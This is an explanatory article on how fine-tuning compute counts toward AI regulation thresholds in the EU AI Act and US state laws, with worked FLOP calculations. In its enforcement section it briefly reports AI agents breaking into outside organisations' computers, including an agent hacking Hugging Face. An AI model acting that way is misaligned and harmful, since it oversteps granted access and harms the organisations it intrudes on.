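# Does fine-tuning ever use enough compute to trigger AI regulation?

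## What is training compute, and why do laws count it?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Under several AI laws, a company takes on legal duties once its model's total passes a fixed number. These duties can include testing the model for dangerous abilities or reporting it to a regulator. The best-known threshold in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 is 10^25 operations, a one followed by 25 zeros. US rules have used 10^26.

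Those numbers suit companies that build very large models from scratch. Most people who train a model fine-tune one that somebody else has built, which means they adjust it to their own purpose. A hospital, for instance, might adapt a downloadable model to its clinical notes. Fine-tuning adds operations, and under the EU's rules, someone who adds enough of them can become legally responsible as a provider of the model. Working out whether a real fine-tune adds that many is mostly arithmetic.

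### Totals and speeds

The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. A FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as one addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a training run, whereas chip makers quote a chip's speed in FLOP per second. The two are easy to confuse because people often write both as "FLOPs".

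Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, would complete 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it ran for a week at its peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a total, so the same training run counts equally towards it on fast or slow chips.

### Where the operations come from

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training repeats two steps. In the forward pass, the tokens go through the layers and the model outputs a prediction, typically of the next token. In the backward pass, the computer works back from the error in that prediction to calculate how to change each parameter to reduce the error.

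*CWM* (2025), Meta's report on an open-weight coding model (one whose parameters anyone can download), sets out how to count the operations. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The backward pass takes about twice as many, which adds four more. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research group that keeps a database of AI training runs, explains that each layer needs one calculation for the change in its own parameters and another to pass the error back to the previous layer. Each of these takes about as many operations as the forward pass. Updating the parameters adds very little, since it happens once per batch, and a batch can hold millions of tokens.

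So training costs six operations per parameter per token. With P parameters and D tokens, the training compute C is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) made this estimate standard. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include the same formula for companies that need to check their totals against the AI Act.

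The formula leaves out the compute that a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, uses to compare each token with the tokens before it. This operation is called attention, and the compute it needs grows with the length of the text. *CWM* puts the extra compute per token at 6 × d × L × S, where d is the width of the model's layers, L is the number of layers and S is the length of the text in tokens. With that model's published dimensions and texts of 8,192 tokens, attention adds about a tenth to the total. At 131,072 tokens, full attention in every layer would take more compute than everything else in the model combined, which is one reason Meta's team restricted three layers in four to a shorter window. Training on very long texts therefore needs the extra term, but the simple formula is good enough for ordinary fine-tuning on short documents.

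### Which parameters to count

Many large models now use a design called a mixture of experts, in which parts of the network come in many parallel copies with different parameters. These copies are called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. The skipped parameters require no computation, so P in the formula should be the number of active parameters, those used for a given token. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method page for its database, counts only the active experts for this reason.

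Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, makes a good worked example. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), its technical report, the model has 1.04 trillion parameters in all. For each token it selects 8 of 384 experts, so that only about 32 billion parameters are active. Moonshot pretrained it on 15.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a little under a third of 10^25. Using the total parameter count in the formula would give about 9.7 × 10^25, some thirty-two times too much, and would place the model far above the EU's threshold instead of below it. The Commission's guidelines do define P as the total number of parameters, but they give the formula for "dense" models, in which every parameter is active for every token, so the total and active counts are the same.

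Newer models fall on either side of K2 in training compute. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an unrelated Korean model with 33 billion active parameters out of 688 billion, trained on about 8.5 trillion tokens, or 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, Moonshot's larger model of July 2026, has 104 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion. If Moonshot had trained K3 on as much text as K2, its pretraining would have taken 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under 10^25.

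### Checking the total against the chips

Training compute can also be calculated without knowing anything about the model. It equals the number of chips multiplied by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and their utilisation, which is the share of that peak the job achieved. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 per cent as the typical utilisation for large training runs.

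In one of the Commission's examples, training a language model took 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia H100s. At half the chip's peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The same method can convert FLOP into chip time. Kimi K2's 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP would take roughly 2.1 million H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation. That much usage would be hard to omit from a cloud provider's invoices. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because people usually have to guess the utilisation.

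### Ways of training a model

*Pretraining* builds a model from scratch. The parameters start as random numbers, and the developer trains the model on trillions of tokens until it predicts text well. The result is a base model, which others can modify.

*Full-parameter fine-tuning* continues training an existing model on a smaller, more selective set of examples, and updates every parameter. Each token takes the same six operations per parameter as in pretraining, so the total is lower only because there are fewer tokens. For example, Meta's coding model has 32 billion parameters, and its first two stages of training covered 13 trillion tokens, which took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. It was then fine-tuned on 100 billion tokens, which took about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP. That is less than one per cent of the compute used in the earlier stages, even though 100 billion tokens is a lot of text for fine-tuning.

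*Adapter fine-tuning* freezes the base model and trains a small set of added parameters. The best-known version is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It saves a lot of memory but much less arithmetic than newcomers tend to expect, because every token still has to pass through the whole base model.

*Continued pretraining* trains all of a model's parameters on a large new body of text, from billions to trillions of tokens, often to teach it a new language or professional field. The second stage of Meta's run, which used 5 trillion tokens of code-related data, was much the same kind of training, except that the same developer did both stages.

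In *reinforcement-learning fine-tuning*, the model generates attempts at a task, called rollouts. A program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer therefore uses chips both to generate text and to train the model on it, and may generate far more text than the model learns from. Meta's team, for example, dropped rollouts whose scores gave the model nothing to learn.

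*Distillation* trains a "student" model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". This is ordinary training for the student, so 6PD applies. Generating the examples with the teacher takes additional compute.

### Why legislators chose compute

The first drafts of the AI Act regulated AI by use, with stricter duties for systems in areas such as hiring or medical care. According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, ChatGPT and similar models arrived while the law was still being negotiated, and lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models, meaning those that can do a wide range of tasks. Instead of listing uses, lawmakers now needed a way to pick out models, preferably before anyone had put them to use.

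There was a reasonable scientific basis for using compute to estimate a model's capabilities. Kaplan and colleagues had trained language models across a huge range of sizes and found that prediction error fell along a smooth curve as compute rose. On their best-fitting curve, ten times the compute cuts the error measure by about 11 per cent. The trend held over many orders of magnitude, and in the years that followed, the models trained with the most compute were generally also the most capable. Recital 111 of the AI Act, part of the preamble that explains the law's reasoning, describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", based on the state of the art when the Act came into force.

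Timing mattered as much, because a developer can calculate 6PD from the planned model size and amount of data before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. According to Recital 112, providers can tell in advance that a general-purpose model will exceed the threshold because training one takes considerable planning, including the allocation of compute beforehand. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the EU's research service, propose that a company should notify the regulator when it commits resources to pretraining.

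A total in FLOP is also hard to dispute. In its guidelines, the Commission favours it because it combines model size and the amount of data in one figure that providers can estimate fairly easily, and it accepts estimates within 30 per cent. Heim and Koessler, who made the fullest early case for compute thresholds, add that an outsider can check the figure through the company that supplied the chips, without seeing the model or its data. They also consider it difficult to game, because using less compute with the same methods makes the model worse, whereas a developer can tune a model to score badly on a particular test without losing much.

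Their last argument is that a high threshold spares universities and small firms the cost of compliance without a written exemption, because training runs that large are expensive. They estimated in 2024 that a 10^25 FLOP run cost around $7 million in chip rental and a 10^26 run around $70 million.

None of these people thought that compute measures danger. Heim and Koessler call it a crude proxy and want it used only as a first filter, with the safeguards a company must adopt based on tests of the model itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes much the same position.

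But Heim and Koessler disagreed with the EU's lawmakers about fine-tuning. They advised regulators to count only pretraining. The scaling research dealt with pretraining, they wrote, and fine-tuning usually came to about one per cent of the pretraining total. The highest share they knew of was 14 per cent, apart from a small robotics model whose fine-tuning used twice its pretraining compute. Recounting for every modified version of every model would also burden many people for little benefit. Recital 111 nevertheless lists fine-tuning among the activities that count towards the total. The one-per-cent figure fairly described developers' practice in early 2024, but nothing in the formula limits fine-tuning to that share.

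### The scale from 10^18 to 10^26

Each row below stands for ten times as much compute as the row above it. The legal figures appear here as numbers only.

| FLOP | A training job or quantity of that order | Legal figure |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | The original transformer of 2017, by Epoch AI's estimate: 7.0 × 10^18 | |
| 10^19 | A machine running at 10^15 FLOP per second for a day: 8.6 × 10^19 | |
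| 10^20 | One A100 chip at peak speed for a week: 1.9 × 10^20 | |
| 10^21 | ImageGPT, an image model of 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate: 8.1 × 10^21 | |
| 10^22 | Fine-tuning on examples for Meta's coding model: 1.9 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^22 (EU, a third of 10^23) |
| 10^23 | The European Commission's 370,000-hour example: 6.5 × 10^23 | 10^23 (EU) |
| 10^24 | Pretraining of Kimi K2: 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 (EU, a third of 10^25) |
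| 10^25 | Kimi K2's pretraining about three times over | 10^25 (EU) |
| 10^26 | Kimi K2's pretraining about 33 times over | 10^26 (US) |

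## What does the EU AI Act require of someone who modifies a model?

Most people who fine-tune a model have no duties under the AI Act for the model itself. The Act's duties for general-purpose AI models fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Under Recital 97, fine-tuning a model can produce a new one, but no article of the Act specifies how large a change must be for the person who made it to count as the new model's provider.

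Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a downstream modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A downstream modifier is anyone who changes a general-purpose AI model, other than the original provider or someone acting for it.

The guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the Commission calls its test "indicative", which leaves it room to decide otherwise in a particular case. But only the Commission can enforce these duties on model providers, and it has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company planning a large fine-tune would be unwise to ignore them.

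### The lines at 10^23 and 10^25

The one-third criterion applies only if the base model is a general-purpose AI model. Article 3(63) defines this as a model that has "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Few companies could apply that definition with confidence, so the Commission added a simpler test in section 2.1 of the guidelines. A model probably qualifies if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. Training a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data typically takes about that much compute. The Commission proposed a lower figure in its consultation but raised it after deciding that some of its smaller example models, which universities and non-profits had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative.

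A model's actual abilities override the 10^23 FLOP threshold in deciding whether it is general-purpose. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is not a general-purpose model, while an unusually versatile one trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is. In principle, this could help someone who specialises a model so heavily that it loses its other abilities, though fine-tuned chatbots normally keep most of theirs.

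The 10^25 FLOP threshold has a firmer legal basis, because it is in Article 51(2) of the Act. A general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, whatever its compute, if it finds the model's capabilities or impact equivalent.

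### Why a third, and a third of what

Kimi K2's pretraining took about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, so someone who modifies it becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of that, or 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP. To reach that threshold with full-parameter fine-tuning, they would have to train K2 on about 5.2 trillion tokens, a third as many as Moonshot used.

The Commission set the threshold relative to the base model's training compute because it wants to treat models equally whatever their number of parameters (guidelines, section 3.2). Running a given dataset through a model takes more compute if the model has more parameters. Someone who trained a very large model on a modest dataset might therefore cross a fixed FLOP threshold, while someone who trained a small model on much more data would not.

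This reasoning works better for the size of the base model than for the amount of data it was trained on. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens takes the same compute whether the model was originally trained on 1 trillion tokens or 15 trillion. But the modifier would become a provider only in the first case, because the threshold is 333 billion tokens there and 5 trillion in the second. A heavily trained model may well take more training to change, which would justify the difference, but the Commission does not argue this.

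The European Commission's guidelines give little reason for setting the threshold at a third of the original model's training compute rather than a tenth or a half. The Commission expects a modification of that size to change the model significantly and to use enough new data for the copyright rules to matter. If the base is a systemic-risk model, it adds, the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how so large a modification would change the risks. The guidelines cite no experiments to support these expectations. The broader test is whether the modification causes a significant change in the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk", and the Commission uses compute as a substitute that companies can check.

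In July 2025, the European Commission wrote that few modifications might meet the compute criterion at the time. It called the criterion "primarily forward-looking" because the compute used for modifications may grow. The Commission also says, in its published answers to common questions, that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

### What a modifier owes after crossing the line

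For an ordinary general-purpose model, the duties are mostly paperwork. Recital 109 of the Act limits them to the modification, and the Commission applies that limit to each duty in Article 53:

- The modifier keeps technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and gives information to companies that build products on the modified model. Both need to cover only the changes.
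- The modifier adopts a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publishes a summary of the training content. Both need to cover only the data used in the modification.

Under Article 54, a modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

Modifiers who release their model under a free and open-source licence do not have to provide the documentation or appoint a representative, as long as they publish the parameters and do not charge for the model. They must still provide the copyright policy and the summary. A company that offers its modified model only through its own paid service does not qualify for the exemption, even if the base model was free to download.

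If the base is a systemic-risk model, a modifier who becomes the provider of the new version also becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model under section 3.2.2, because the law presumes that the new version has high-impact capabilities too. Article 55 then imposes additional safety duties. The modifier must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it against attack.

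The modifier also has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the criterion or learning that the modification will meet it, which can happen before training has finished. The notification must include an estimate of the compute to two significant figures and an explanation of how the modifier arrived at the estimate. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers submit the notification through a secure platform called EU SEND.

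Under Recital 109, the limit on a modifier's obligations is general, but the Commission specifies it only for documentation, copyright and the training-data summary. It sets no such limit on the safety duties, and one would be hard to apply because nobody can test a modification for dangerous abilities separately from the model that contains it.

A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the criterion, but it must supply evidence, such as benchmark results showing that the model is well behind the most advanced ones. Safeguards do not help the argument, because the Commission still counts risks that are well managed. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case.

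These requirements apply only if the modified model is on the EU market. A company that uses a model internally can be covered, even if it doesn't sell access to it, when that use is essential to a service the company provides to others or affects people's rights in the EU. Research and prototyping before release are not covered.

Someone who modifies a model but stays under the compute threshold may still have obligations under the rest of the Act, which regulates AI systems largely by their use. A hospital that adapts a model to its clinical notes will use far less than a third of the base model's training compute. But if it uses the result in decisions about patients, it may have to follow the separate rules for high-risk AI systems, which apply regardless of training compute.

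### When the original provider does the fine-tuning

The one-third criterion does not apply to the company that built the model. Under section 2.2 of the guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with its large pretraining run and includes everything the provider later does to the model, before or after release. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's commentary, confirms that the provider's own fine-tuning never produces a new model under the guidelines. A provider that doubled its model's compute would only have to update its existing documentation.

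The provider's compute total accumulates throughout the model's lifecycle. Even a provider that expects to stay below 10^25 FLOP must monitor this total and notify the Commission if later fine-tuning takes it over that limit. Downstream modifiers have no comparable duty as long as their compute stays below the one-third threshold.

Many companies let customers fine-tune a model through an API, an online interface. The customer supplies the examples but never receives the parameters, so it is not always clear whether the customer or the original provider modified the model. The Commission says such cases need individual assessment and that control over the parameters may be an important factor. Some fine-tuning that customers order and pay for could therefore count towards the original provider's compute total.

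### When the modifier does not know the base's compute

Many developers do not publish their training compute, so someone modifying a model may be unable to calculate a third of it. The Commission therefore set two fallback thresholds. If the base is a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

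If a base model took 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a modifier who knows that figure becomes a provider by using more than 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP. For a modifier who can neither know nor estimate it, the threshold is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about sixty times lower. The last column below applies only to modifiers who can't know or estimate the base model's compute. It doesn't apply to people modifying Kimi K2 or A.X K2, because both developers published enough to calculate the total.

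| Base model | Training compute (FLOP) | Line if the figure is known or can be estimated | Line if it is neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, just above the 10^23 line | 1.0 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| A.X K2 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 5.7 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Ordinary, worked example | 5.9 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Systemic-risk | 2.0 × 10^25 | 6.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
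| Systemic-risk | 1.0 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

The fallback in effect treats every base model as the smallest in its class, so not knowing the base model's compute almost never helps the modifier. It could help in the unusual case where the Commission has designated a model as systemic-risk even though its compute was well below 10^25 FLOP.

For a model with 32 billion active parameters, 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP is enough for about 170 billion tokens of full-parameter training. Meta used fewer tokens, 100 billion, to fine-tune CWM, its 32-billion-parameter coding model from 2025, but 170 billion is an ordinary amount for continued pretraining.

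A modifier therefore has good reason to find out how much compute was used to train the base model, but the Act is of limited help. In its answers to common questions, the Commission lists computational resources among the things a provider documents for the authorities, but not among the things it must give to companies building on the model. Those companies do get the architecture and parameters, and information about the kind and origin of the training data. A modifier who knows the parameter count still needs the number of training tokens to estimate compute with 6PD. Providers of ordinary open-source models may not have to give modifiers even this documentation.

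The fallback applies only if the modifier cannot estimate the figure either. Many developers of open-weight models publish both the parameter count and the number of training tokens, which is enough for an estimate. The case is harder to judge when the developer has published only the model's size. The modifier might guess the amount of data from similar models, but that guess could easily be off by more than the 30 per cent that the Commission allows. Since a higher estimate raises the modifier's threshold, it would be sensible to keep a record of the reasoning.

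### A gap just below 10^25

If a base model is slightly below 10^25 FLOP, a modification too small to meet the one-third criterion can still take the total past the 10^25 presumption threshold. Suppose that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on as much text as K2 and added little compute afterwards. K3's training would then have used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If another company downloaded K3 and continued its pretraining on about 500 billion tokens, it would use about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about 3 per cent of the base model's compute, and it would bring the total to 10^25. Slightly more training would put the modified model above the threshold.

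Cumulative training compute covers any weights that a model started from, so the modified model's total includes K3's training. Under Article 51(2), it is therefore presumed to be a systemic-risk model, whose provider has safety duties. But the company that modified K3 used far less than a third of K3's training compute, so the guidelines do not treat that company as a provider. Moonshot is the provider of K3, but K3 is below the threshold, and another company's training does not count towards K3's lifecycle. Section 3.2.2 covers only modifications of models already classed as systemic-risk. Read literally, the rules leave nobody responsible for the modified model.

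The gap affects base models trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. If a base took C FLOP, a single modification that uses no more than a third of that compute brings the total to at most 4/3 × C, which exceeds 10^25 only if C is above 7.5 × 10^24. Anyone who takes a smaller base past 10^25 in a single modification must have used more than a third of C, and so becomes the provider.

Although a 3 per cent difference in compute would rarely affect a model's abilities, this gap matters because the base model may never have been assessed either. When someone makes a small change to a systemic-risk model, the original provider has already tested it and taken measures against its risks, and the Commission's reasoning implies that those assessments can allow for small modifications. The original provider of a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP has no legal duty to do that work. If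 Moonshot had trained K3 on the extra 500 billion tokens itself and crossed that threshold, it would have had to notify the Commission and take on all the safety duties.

The Commission could deal with such a case in two ways. Because the one-third criterion is only indicative, it could return to the broader test and argue that entering the systemic-risk class is a significant change in systemic risk. That would make the modifier responsible, an odd result for someone who had checked the published threshold and stayed well below it. Alternatively, the Commission could designate K3 itself as a systemic-risk model, if its capabilities justified that. Moonshot would then have to assess the base model, but the modifier would still have no obligations. The Court of Justice might also hold that a company selling a modified model under its own name is its provider under the Act's definition, regardless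 of the guidelines. Until one of these happens, the safest assumption for a modifier is that responsibility is unsettled.

If the modifier could neither know nor estimate K3's compute, a fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP would apply, and the modifier's 3 × 10^23 FLOP would make it a provider after all. But it could not calculate that total compute had passed 10^25 FLOP.

Section 3.2 also has no rule for adding up modifications by different companies. If three companies modified a model in turn, and each added 30 per cent to the compute of the version it received, the total would more than double. None of them would become a provider if each measured its contribution against the version it received.

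### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate a model, and require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine providers up to 3 per cent of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the Commission prefers to start with informal technical discussions and use its formal powers only if those are not enough. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began.

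The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) summarised press reports of two sets of requests. One went to selected developers of the most advanced models and covered how they protect those models from theft and monitor their use. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright, including the summary of training content.

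Public attention has focused on incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into other organisations' computers. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who warned on 11 September that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. A month later Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, spoke publicly about the EU AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), relaying a Euronews report, links the requests to an OpenAI agent that hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that gained access to three outside organisations. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

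None of these accounts mentions a downstream modifier among the companies contacted. The copyright requests seem the most likely to reach one, because the copyright duties apply to every provider, including a modifier above the compute threshold.

Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Someone who becomes a provider today by modifying one of these models probably cannot rely on that extension, because it applies to the original model throughout its lifecycle, which does not include modifications by someone else.

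Lawmakers amended the AI Act in July 2026 but barely changed these rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. In the chapter on general-purpose models, it changed only Article 56(6), on the codes of practice that providers can sign to show compliance, and left Articles 51 to 55 as they were. The web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still has the version of 18 July 2025.

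The amendment's new Articles 75a to 75d give the AI Office enforcement powers over AI systems, meaning the products built on models. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial online guide, instead presents these powers as applying to providers of general-purpose models. The powers could still affect someone who modifies a model, because the AI Office alone oversees most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. A company that crosses the one-third threshold and sells its own application would probably answer to the AI Office for both the application and the model. Penalties for refusing to cooperate over the application can reach 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

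### Should the 10^25 line move?

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP, the first being GPT-4, released in March 2023. The number has almost certainly grown since, because chips have improved and many companies could already afford a training run of that size in 2024.

Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the figure without a new law, by adopting a delegated act. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. The Omnibus kept this power.

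The argument for raising the compute threshold is based on the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models. The Commission accepts in its guidelines that this level rises over time, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer close to the most advanced. Their providers can contest the presumption, but each has to do so separately and comply in the meantime.

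There is also a reasonable case for leaving the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Article 51(3) mentions two kinds of progress that might justify changing it. More efficient hardware brings 10^25 FLOP within reach of more companies, which favours a higher threshold. Better algorithms favour a lower one, because a model trained with 10^25 FLOP today can do more than one trained with the same compute in 2023. The Act's wording supports a higher threshold, since it compares models with each other. But a model does not become safer when others overtake it, so anyone worried about what it can do in absolute terms would not want to exempt it for that reason.

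If the Commission raised the threshold for presuming systemic risk from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, some modifiers would face lighter duties but take them on at a hundredth of the compute. Suppose a base model used 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but its developer has not published the figure and outsiders cannot estimate it. It is a systemic-risk model today, so the fallback threshold for modifying it is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. After the change, it would normally become an ordinary general-purpose model, and the fallback threshold would drop to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

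## Which rules outside the EU count fine-tuning compute?

Outside the EU, the usual threshold is 10^26 FLOP, ten times the figure at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. California, New York, Illinois and South Korea all use it and count later fine-tuning toward a model's total. The California and New York laws impose duties only on companies that used that much compute themselves, so fine-tuning a base model that already exceeds the threshold does not by itself make a company subject to those duties.

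### California

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Much like the EU's general-purpose models, foundation models are trained on broad data and suit many different tasks.

The total covers the model's initial training and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. If a start-up downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and tunes it on a thousand examples, the result is a frontier model, because the base model's training compute alone exceeds the threshold.

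That does not make the start-up a frontier developer, and the act's duties fall on frontier developers. Section 22757.11(h) limits the term to a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute on it to meet the 10^26 FLOP specification. The company that built the base model, not the start-up, used nearly all of the 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

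The definition of a frontier developer is best read as requiring a company to have used more than 10^26 FLOP itself. A lawyer could argue that the start-up inherits the base model's compute, because the definition refers back to the specification for a frontier model, which adds the original training run to the total. But then everyone who trains a frontier model would be a frontier developer, and the words about what the person has used would have no effect. The Legislature also wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and a California Assembly analysis of the bill describes its targets as developers who "harness an extraordinarily high amount of compute power".

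Hardly anyone could do that by fine-tuning. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so someone fine-tuning it would have to train all its parameters on about 160 trillion tokens, roughly ten times as many as Moonshot used to pretrain K2.

The fine-tuning clause has more effect on companies that build their own models. A developer that uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and then 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning has made a frontier model. If California counted only pretraining, as Heim and Koessler recommended, that developer would stay below the threshold.

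When two companies each do part of the training, California's law may not count either as a frontier developer. If one releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and the other adds 2 × 10^25, the result is a frontier model, but neither company has used 10^26 FLOP. The EU has a similar gap for base models just below 10^25 FLOP, but only until the modifier uses more than a third of the base model's compute. California's gap is much wider, because each company could contribute 9 × 10^25 FLOP without becoming a frontier developer.

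Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The act's civil penalty, up to $1 million per violation, applies only to these large developers.

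A frontier developer must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", however little compute the modification took. Large developers set their own criteria for what is substantial and explain them in their frameworks. Because the wording is not limited to a company's own models, a frontier developer might also have to publish a report when it releases a fine-tuned version of a competitor's open-weight model. A start-up releasing the same model would not have to, provided it isn't a frontier developer itself.

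California's Department of Technology must review these definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards. It can recommend a different figure, but only the Legislature can adopt one.

### New York

In its original form, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, classed a model as a frontier model if it used more than 10^26 operations and its compute cost more than $100 million. The act had no clause on fine-tuning, but it also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as one if the compute for it cost more than $5 million. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $5 million would buy about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, a fourteenth of the 10^26 threshold.

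The clause applied to "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to give a smaller model similar capabilities. It could have covered some fine-tunes, because companies often fine-tune a small model on a larger one's answers. However, the duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a start-up that had spent only $6 million, on a single distilled model, would have had none.

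Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers would amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), repeals the original article and copies California's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer almost word for word. In both states, therefore, a light fine-tune of a model above 10^26 FLOP is a frontier model, but the company that tuned it is not a frontier developer.

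The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) calls the scope of the two laws identical, apart from a few qualifiers in New York's. For example, New York exempts academic research at its accredited universities, and covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. New York's law also imposes slightly heavier duties. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and repeat violations can cost large developers $3 million each.

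New York's amendment dropped the distillation clause, although some commentary still describes it as law. *Beyond FLOPs*, a critique of compute thresholds by the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, treats the old clause as evidence that regulators were catching up with newer training methods, and mentions an Arizona bill with the same test. Under the amended wording, a student model's total includes the compute used to train it and any model it started from, but nothing in the wording adds the compute used to train its teacher.

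The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Illinois

Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The act goes further than the other two laws by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It uses the same 10^26 figure, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

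The Illinois bill's wording on whose compute counts is looser than California's. The version in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for one, without California's phrase about the compute the person has used. A strict regulator might argue that anyone who fine-tunes a huge model has trained a frontier model, and that the model's total compute meets the specification.

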